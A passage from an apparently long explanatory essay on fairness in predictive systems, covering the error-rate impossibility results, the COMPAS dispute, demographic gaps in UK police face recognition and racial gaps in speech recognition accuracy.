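| PPV | False negative rate | FPR at base rate 50% | FPR at base rate 30% | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 26.7 points | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10% | 10.0% | 4.3% | 5.7 points | 2.3 |
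| 99% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.6 points | 2.3 |

The ratio depends only on the two base rates, which engineers don't control. If a system flags at least some people correctly, the conflict disappears only when the base rates are equal or the system never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

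- Scores mean what they claim in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome. This is slightly stricter than calibration as defined earlier.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

The proof is short. Let *y* be the average score of people with the outcome and *x* the average score of people without it. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

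*p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

The second and third conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1 − *p*), and the equation can hold for both groups only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0. Everyone with the outcome then scores 100% and everyone else scores 0%, which is perfect prediction.

If the base rates are equal, a system can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the same score, though that score would not distinguish between people. A system can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

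The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so it gives no reason to prefer judges to algorithms. It also supports part of the case for reliability, because a system that predicted recorded outcomes perfectly would avoid the conflict. But those outcomes may include unfair arrests, which the system would also predict.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of this conflict is COMPAS, a commercial tool whose scores appear in the criminal-justice records that Cooper and colleagues used. It rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and its documentation defines reoffending as "a new misdemeanor or felony arrest within two years". Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial.

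In 2016, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica compared two years of the county's scores with defendants' later records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts correct and incorrect predictions, treating any score of 5 or more as a flag. The rates below follow from those counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
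| Flagged as medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 67% |
| Share of flags that were correct (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

COMPAS was similarly accurate for Black and white defendants, but its errors differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, it had flagged Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated white defendants as low risk far more often than Black defendants. ProPublica also estimated that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. It concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

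Northpointe, the developer, later became equivant, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that the right test was whether a flag meant the same thing for both races. The shares of correct flags were close, at 63% and 59%. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

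Northpointe also cited its ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. According to ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the company claimed that the similar curves for Black and white defendants disproved ProPublica's analysis. But two groups can have the same curve and be at different points on it at the same threshold. At the threshold ProPublica used, the true positive rate was 72% for Black defendants and 52% for white defendants, and the false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

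Some critics said that ProPublica's threshold was too low. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at the higher threshold they preferred. She also showed that some imbalance was unavoidable at any threshold where flags were equally likely to be correct for both races, because the two groups' base rates differed.

Her formula can also show the share of the gap that comes from base rates. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV (61%) and its overall false negative rate (37%) in both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. On ProPublica's figures, then, a version of COMPAS that was equally accurate for both races by these two measures would still have had a gap of 16 points, about three quarters of the actual 21.

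*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the newsroom had built the dataset behind those figures. The mistake had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the base rates and the share of correct flags, but has little effect on accuracy or on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's central finding still holds.

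Both sides were broadly right about the numbers. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about values, specifically whether a score should mean the same thing for everyone or whether people of each race should face comparable errors. More accurate scores cannot settle that question. The choice matters to defendants if a flag brings a harsher penalty. Suppose, adapting an example from Chouldechova, that every flag added a year to a sentence. Among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would then serve on average about two and a half months more than white defendants.

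### Different risks under one standard

The most important reply to ProPublica is that the error rates do differ, but the difference doesn't show discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a fair system should estimate each person's risk as well as possible and then treat people with similar risks alike. In practice this means applying one risk threshold to everybody, set according to the harms and benefits of detention. For example, if preventing a violent crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%.

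Detaining everyone above a fixed risk threshold can produce the COMPAS pattern without any bias. For example, a court might detain anyone whose risk is above 25%, in two groups of 1,000 defendants where each person's true risk is either 10% or 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 40% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants with a 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Base rate | 25% | 16% |
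| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 300 / 750 = 40% | 120 / 840 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50 / 250 = 20% | 80 / 160 = 50% |

The scores are exactly right, and the court treats any two defendants with the same risk identically. Group A has a much higher false positive rate only because more of its members are above the threshold, including many who would not reoffend. Economists call this *infra-marginality*. The fairness of a threshold depends on how the court treats people at the margin, close to the threshold, but a false positive rate also averages over people far above and below it.

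In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) give a medical example. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans in a national health survey had diabetes. If doctors screen everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5%, they screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lowering it to 1% for white patients. They would then miss some Asian patients at relatively high risk and screen some white patients with little reason to be screened.

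Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy that is best for each patient violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates.

Equal error rates can also be a sign of worse predictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel built a model of violent reoffending from the Broward County data. When they paired a defendant who reoffended with one of the same race who did not, the model scored the one who reoffended higher in 76% of pairs for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants. Its false positive rate was still much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then blurred the scores of Black defendants by merging people with low and high risks. The false positive rates became equal only when the model ranked Black defendants correctly in 57% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from chance. A regulator who demanded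 equal false positive rates could therefore reward a developer for making a tool less accurate for Black defendants.

A group's false positive rate can also fall as its members become worse off. Suppose that 1,000 defendants from a group would not reoffend, and a court wrongly detains 200 of them, a rate of 20%. The police then arrest 1,000 more people from that group for minor drug offenses. None of them would reoffend, and the court releases them all. The rate halves to 10%, although the court still wrongly detains 200 people and the police have arrested 1,000 more.

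### What the reply assumes

These examples show convincingly that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination. They don't show that a system with such a gap is fair, since a higher false positive rate can also mean that one group faces a lower threshold for being flagged. Even when the threshold is the same for everyone, wrong flags may harm more members of one group, and people who object to unequal burdens from a neutral rule can still object to that.

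The reply also assumes that the scores are the best available estimates of risk, which calibration cannot guarantee. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to reject Black applicants and scores everyone by zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still reject nearly all Black applicants if they live in zip codes with high default rates, even those whose income and credit history would easily qualify them.

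Careless measurement can have a similar effect. In the diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues added noise to the age and body-mass data of Asian patients used to train the model. The model's scores stayed calibrated but moved toward the group's average. The share of Asian patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%. Here unreliable data caused the unequal treatment, and better measurement would remove it.

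COMPAS itself falls short of the standard when it scores women. Among defendants with a score of 7, about 55% of women and 65% of men reoffended, so a single threshold on the score is stricter for women. A model that includes sex as an input would be more accurate and fairer in this sense. Wisconsin's Supreme Court has allowed courts to use such a model in sentencing, but doing so can raise legal problems elsewhere.

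The most serious assumption is that the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that errors in recorded outcomes, which they call label bias, are "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning". Suppose that 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 90% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. If the police arrest nobody by mistake, the recorded base rates are 36% and 24%. An accurate tool would predict different risks of arrest for the two groups, and a defender could cite that difference to explain the tool's unequal error rates, even though it came entirely from how often the police caught reoffenders in each group.

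How much this undermines the reply depends on the crime. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit drug offenses are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who do the same. For violent crime, the racial makeup of those arrested is consistent with victims' reports and with people's accounts of their own offending. The reply is therefore fairly strong for their own analysis, which used violent re-arrest (21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants). It is weaker for the general COMPAS score that ProPublica examined, because that score also covers minor offenses.

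Comparing COMPAS with similar tools would not reveal the problem. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, other tools that use arrests to measure crime would probably give similar scores, and their agreement could create a false sense of security. A medical algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure their needs had the same kind of flaw.

### Where the two views part on the facts

Supporters of both views can accept the arithmetic. Their disagreement is about how real systems behave, and it comes down to four questions.

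| Question | What to expect if reliability brings fairness | What to expect if the two are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Do gaps close as accuracy rises? | The groups with the most errors improve most, so both the absolute gap and the ratio shrink. | The absolute gap may shrink, but the ratio stays high or grows. |
| Do robust training methods share their gains? | Groups that are rare in the training data gain most. | The average improves while some groups gain little or lose. |
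| Does fairness survive new conditions? | A system that stays accurate in a new place also keeps its error rates equal. | Average accuracy holds up while gaps open between groups. |
| Is the target the right one? | The records are close enough to the truth that better predictions mean fairer decisions. | Better predictions reproduce the unfairness in the records. |

Researchers can investigate the first three questions by measuring each group's errors before and after a change to the system or its surroundings. For the fourth, they need evidence from outside the system's records, such as surveys of crime victims to compare with arrests.

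## Face recognition: whether better accuracy evens out false matches

Face recognition offers the clearest test of whether gaps between groups close as accuracy rises. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, so researchers can check a system's answers against the truth. They can't do that for predictions of offending when the only record is an arrest. Laboratories have also measured error rates by demographic group for years, on algorithms that range from poor to almost perfect.

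### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists and gives the pair a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match.

In *one-to-one* matching, the system checks whether a person is who they claim to be. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's, and an airport gate compares a traveler with their passport photograph. A false negative rejects the right person, and a false positive accepts someone else.

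In *one-to-many* matching, the system compares one photograph, called the probe, with every image in a collection and returns the closest. The government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) lists three ways British police do this. Retrospective searches start from an image taken at or after a crime, often by a security camera. Live systems scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. In operator-initiated searches, an officer photographs someone with a phone to find out who they are.

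Searching a large collection multiplies the chances of a false match. If *f* is the chance that photographs of two different people match, and a search covers *N* images, the chance of at least one false match is roughly

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*N*</sup>

Suppose *f* is one in a million for group A and ten in a million for group B, and the system compares each person only with others from the same group.

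| Images searched | Group A | Group B | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.0009 points | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 8.5 points | 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | 53.7 points | 6.6 |

A difference too small for a phone owner to notice can therefore become large in a police search, and operators of large searches need much stricter thresholds. The formula is only a guide. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running summary of the institute's tests, some algorithms do not search by making separate comparisons, so evaluators have to test their searches directly.

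### From Gender Shades to NIST's 2019 study

*Gender Shades* (2018), the audit that made the subject famous, tested a technology related to face recognition: software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by gender and skin tone. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after the three companies had updated their products.

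| Company | Overall error, first and second audit | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3%, then 0.5% | 20.8%, then 1.5% | 0.0%, then 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0%, then 1.6% | 34.5%, then 4.1% | 0.8%, then 0.5% |
| IBM | 12.1%, then 4.4% | 34.7%, then 17.0% | 0.3%, then 0.3% |

Accuracy and equality improved together here, which was almost inevitable. The programs already made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men, so any large improvement in the average had to come from fewer mistakes about other people. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was still more than 50 times its rate for lighter-skinned men.

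The second audit also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These gaps were similar to those in the other companies' products before *Gender Shades*. Five companies is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the other companies closed their gaps because *Gender Shades* had published them, since general progress in the field had not closed the gaps at Amazon and Kairos.

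In December 2019, NIST published a much larger study of face recognition proper, which tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Most algorithms had the highest rates for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and the lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs are a cause. False negative rates differed much less.

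In one-to-many searches, however, the algorithms with the most equal false positives across groups were also among the most accurate, and their differences were too small for NIST to detect. This is a good argument for the reliability view, but a buyer who chose an accurate algorithm without checking its results by group could still get one with a large gap between groups.

### False matches in good photographs

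According to NIST's current explanation, false negatives depend heavily on image quality. Too little light hides the features of dark-skinned people, too much washes out those of fair-skinned people, and a camera at a fixed height photographs very tall or very short people at a bad angle. Better cameras would help, and so would an algorithm more robust to poor images.

False positive rates vary between groups even when every photograph is excellent, because an algorithm can give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from some groups than from others. This can happen when its developers trained it on few faces from the groups with higher scores. Making such an algorithm robust to bad lighting could narrow the gap in false negatives without changing the gap in false positives.

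NIST measures the false positive gap by comparing high-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 3 pairs in 100,000 match falsely overall, then reports the lowest and highest group rates and the ratio between them, among other measures. Because the overall rate is the same for every algorithm, the ratio measures only how unevenly false matches are spread across the groups. The latest table dates from March 2025.

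Software that estimates a person's age from a face, which websites and shops use to keep out minors, has also become more accurate. In a 2024 evaluation of six programs, NIST found that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. The errors were still almost always larger for women than for men.

### The test of the UK's police search

The most detailed public test of a system in police use comes from the UK. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, asked the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national measurement institute, to test the face search algorithm used on the Police National Database, which is made by the German company Cognitec. The database holds about 19 million custody photographs, and police run around 25,000 face searches on it each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. NPL's *Facial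 Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results.

NPL searched about 180,000 real custody photographs for matches to pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The custody photographs included roughly 30,000 each of Asian women, Asian men, Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In 3,513 searches, the collection also contained a picture of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any match was false.

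When NPL applied no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. It ranked the right person second in two others and could not process the remaining photograph. Accuracy was nearly perfect overall and almost identical in every group, so the system is fair by this measure.

But the measure leaves out searches for people who are not in the database. Without a threshold, each of these searches also returns a list of faces, all of the wrong people. The next table gives the results at five thresholds. A false positive here is one of these searches that returned at least one match.

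| Threshold | Correct matches, all groups | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

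At a threshold of 0.8, the system found 99% of the people it should have found and made false matches in under 3% of the other searches. The false matches fell almost entirely on Asian and Black people. The average rate for Black people obscures a large difference between men, at 0.4%, and women, at 9.9%. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those aged 42 and over (0.1%).

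Wilding and Boffey reported that the rate in the test for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women, and a parliamentary committee quoted the same multiple for Asian and white faces. Those multiples are very uncertain because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) as large as the rate itself, as expected if it came from a single volunteer. One more false match among the white volunteers could have halved the ratio. The gap is still well established, since the rate of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of only 2.6 percentage points.

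As the threshold increases from 0.70 to 0.80, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white people falls from 39 percentage points to 21 and then to 5.5, while the ratio between the rates rises from about 4 to 10 and then to well over 100. NPL noticed the same pattern in candidate lists, where applying a threshold made false positives rarer in every group but increased the relative imbalance between groups.

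A simple model explains why both happen. In it, the scores for pairs of strangers follow a bell curve in each group, and group B's curve is centered half a standard deviation higher.

| Threshold, in standard deviations above group A's average | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.4 points | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 0.49 points | 4.6 |
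| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.02 points | 7.3 |

The algorithm is the same in every row. A bell curve thins out faster further from its center, so each increase in the threshold removes a larger proportion of group A's false matches than of group B's. The strictest setting is the safest for members of both groups, but it looks the worst to anyone who judges fairness by the ratio. The absolute rate surely matters more to a person who might be wrongly suspected. The ratio is still useful for finding out whether the algorithm has a fault that a better one would not have.

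At the 0.9 setting, the false matches disappeared, but the system missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers, and only 83% of the Black men. At 0.8, it had found about 99% of each of the three groups. No setting in the table combines very few false matches, very few misses and equal treatment, although 0.85 comes fairly close.

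Who is harmed depends on the type of error. NPL explains that in a retrospective search, a false match affects someone in the collection, who might become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the probe image. Most of the wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so a search for a Black woman usually puts other Black women at risk. A missed match helps the offender, if anyone, and leaves the victim without an answer.

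The burden on each group also depends on whom the police are looking for. NPL recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.7 as if the searches had the same ethnic and gender mix as arrests in England and Wales. The first column below comes from those arrest numbers.

| Group | Share of arrests | Share of top-ranked false candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
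| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Asian men make up 7% of the arrests but 27% of the people the system would wrongly put at the top of a list. When NPL instead gave all six groups the same number of searches, Black women made up 37% of the false candidates. NPL concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than bias in the algorithm.

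### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

The police could easily reduce false matches by raising the threshold for a match, and they briefly did. Wilding and Boffey reconstructed the episode in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* from documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces. Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

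The council's documents acknowledged that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and gender, but also described a significant loss of operational effectiveness. At the current volume of about 25,000 searches a month, the two percentages would mean potential matches in roughly 14,000 searches at the lower threshold and 3,500 at the higher one.

Neither the police nor the Home Office has published a count of how many of the lost leads were correct, so it is hard to know how much the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, so many of the lost leads may have been false. But most of NPL's photographs were sharp and well posed. Blurred pictures from security cameras get lower scores even when they show the right person, so a strict threshold probably discards more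 true matches in real investigations than it did in NPL's test. NPL says that operators may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

The police can argue that a match is only a lead. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and both must look for other evidence before acting. If those checks remove nearly all the false matches, a low threshold does little harm to innocent people and helps solve serious crimes. But NPL tested only the algorithm, so its evaluation doesn't show how many false matches the human checks remove. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

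The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the threshold now in use, but the Home Office's *Summary* says that, at the police's setting, the system returns the right person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In NPL's table, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that rate, and the differences in false positives at those thresholds are large. The *Summary* describes the bias as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

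An earlier upgrade of the same database is further evidence that a system can become more accurate without becoming equally accurate for every group. After the Home Office replaced the search algorithm in 2021, the new one found seven times as many correct matches as the old one in the department's tests. Women still had more false positives than men, and performance still varied by race.

The public learned of these findings only in December 2025, when the Home Office published NPL's report. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), NPL had shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers heard of the bias that October. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found out only a week before publication, which its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*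 (2025) called disappointing.

### The replacement algorithm

NPL has also tested a new algorithm that the Home Office has bought from the French company IDEMIA. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of this second test reports that at some settings the algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant variation between groups, though a test can miss a real difference. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports 100% correct matches and no false positives for every group across a range of thresholds.

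This is the best evidence in face recognition for the view that reliability brings fairness. With the Cognitec algorithm, the scores of strangers overlapped with the scores of true matches, so every threshold produced some false matches or missed some true ones, and these errors fell unevenly. If an algorithm completely separates the two sets of scores, an operator can set the threshold between them and make no errors about anyone. Base rates then stop mattering too, because fairness criteria don't conflict when prediction is perfect.

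The result depends on the threshold setting and the photographs. Lord Alton, who chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, asked the government in his March letter, *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), whether police would have to stay within the settings without significant bias. According to a ministerial answer that month in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds. A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces, weighing equal treatment against the need to find true matches. The same judgment led the police to lower the threshold in 2024. On poor images from security cameras, even a very good algorithm may produce scores that overlap again.

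In December 2025, the Home Office expected the new algorithm to enter service during 2026. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (November 4, 2026), it now says that forces can introduce the algorithm "from next year", meaning 2027. Until then, police searches of the national database apparently still rely on the Cognitec algorithm. The Home Office also calls the replacement "highly accurate and without bias", a stronger claim than the finding that it shows no significant variation at some settings.

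The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes a statute covering face recognition and an independent oversight body to enforce standards. The body could seek a court injunction against a police force that broke the rules, and developers would have to submit police technology to independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked who would decide whether a technology works well enough, and whether the new body would have the money to do its job.

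Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* describes audits in which the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, judged police compliance to be weaker for retrospective searches than for live cameras. The ICO listed checks on accuracy and bias among the matters that needed urgent attention.

### Wrongful arrests

A false match does serious harm when officers treat it as an identification. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches after a face search wrongly matched his driver's license photo to an image from a store camera. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2023, the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Detroit's police agreed in 2024 to stop arresting people based on a face search alone. Most of the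 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the US because of a false match are Black.

British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match. In one well-known case, live cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime. He says the Metropolitan Police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was, and he took the force to court.

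Other allegations have followed. Alton's letter mentions several men from ethnic minorities who say police wrongly arrested them after a false match. In one case, reported in February 2026, officers arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away. Alton asked the Home Office how many such arrests there had been and how it was tracking them.

The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales to find out whether anyone had been wrongly arrested after a retrospective search. The inspectors' findings came out by mid-November 2026. They concern 291,341 searches, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor CaraComp.

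Known wrongful arrests don't reliably show how large the gap between groups is. Most become known through lawyers and journalists, and a wrongly arrested person may never learn that a face search was involved. To calculate a rate, an inspector would need the number of searches, false matches and arrests for each group. The arrests do show that the human checks sometimes fail, and the police's case for a low threshold depends on those checks.

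### When the matches are correct

Some critics object to police face recognition however accurate it becomes. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". Two recent British cases show how unequal treatment can arise without false matches.

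Researchers from the University of Cambridge tested Essex Police's live face recognition cameras and found that the system correctly identified Black participants more often than others. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that the force paused its use of the cameras after identifying potential risks of inaccuracy and bias. NPL found no significant difference between groups in its own test.

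Being recognized correctly can also be a disadvantage. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people on a watchlist walk past a camera, and the system recognizes 90 of the Black people and 75 of the white people. Police then stop 15 more Black people than white people, although both groups are equally wanted. The system violates equal opportunity, but an evaluator who looked only at false matches would find nothing wrong. Engineers can close this gap by making the system more accurate for white faces, but police would then stop more white people and no fewer Black people.

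In South Wales, the difference arose before the software did anything. Officers there can photograph someone with a phone and search for the face among custody photographs and other images. Ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people whom officers chose to scan in 2025 and about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). That article summarizes a report in the *Guardian*, based on police figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had obtained. A member of an ethnic minority was thus about four times as likely as a white person to be scanned:

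(24 / 7) / (76 / 93) ≈ 4.2

Population may be the wrong baseline, since officers mostly scan people who are wanted or whom they suspect of a crime. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of arrests in the area, and using arrests as the baseline lowers the figure from 4.2 to about 2.6. That is still a large difference, and arrests may reflect whom officers choose to stop. However, officers scanned only 257 adults and 14 children in the year, so 24% is about 65 people. The force said that the figures raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

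South Wales uses NeoFace, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. NPL tested it in 2023 for the South Wales force and the Metropolitan Police. With live cameras, it found no significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds. Perfect software would not have changed whom the officers chose to photograph. It would have prevented some of those people from being misidentified, but it would also have identified every wanted person among them, while white people wanted for the same offenses went unidentified because officers did not photograph them.

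## Speech, images and language models: whether gaps close as performance rises

The face search algorithm that British police plan to adopt shows no gap between groups at some settings, because it makes no mistakes at those settings. Software that transcribes speech, names the objects in a photograph or answers questions still makes many mistakes, so its average performance can improve a lot while some groups gain little.

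### How researchers score speech recognition

To test speech recognition software, researchers compare its transcript with one made by a person. The word error rate is

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of words the software replaced with a wrong one, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words in the human transcript. Suppose someone says "please call the clinic before noon" and the software writes "please call a clinic before the noon". It has replaced one word and added another, so the rate is 2/6, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words the software can add.

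The measure counts every mistake equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, give the example of a speaker who asked "how do you spell exercise". One system wrote "how do you feel exercise", an error rate of 20%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", which has twice the error rate but is much easier to understand.

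Someone also has to choose what the human transcript includes. *What Counts as an Error?* (Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki, 2026) tested 11 models on stuttered speech and scored each against two transcripts, one with every repetition and one with only the words the speaker intended. The models' ranking depended on which transcript was used. A speech therapist might need the repetitions, while someone dictating an email would want them left out.

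### Black and white speakers in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), the best-known study of race and speech recognition, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through software from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The two sets of recordings totalled 19.8 hours and were similar in the speakers' age and gender.

| System | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
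|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% | 22 points | 2.0 |
| Average of all five | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |

The absolute gap in error rates between Black and white speakers was much smaller for the most accurate system than for the least accurate one, but the ratio between the two groups' error rates was only slightly lower. The averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

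Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a dialect with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. To test whether the errors came from wording or pronunciation, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words. The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high, so pronunciation and rhythm were the likely problem. The researchers suspected the companies had trained their systems on too few recordings of Black speakers.

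The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern US, so region could explain part of the gap. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided this problem by using only speakers from the Pacific Northwest. In 2022 tests, four commercial systems averaged error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for white speakers. These figures are rough because each group had only four speakers.

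### Race and accent in newer systems

Speech recognition has become far more accurate since then. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine freely available models from three generations. One of its datasets contains about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences, so differences in wording cannot explain the gaps. The table shows five of the models, starting with the oldest design.

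| Model | Everyone | Black speakers | White speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 32.2% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 |
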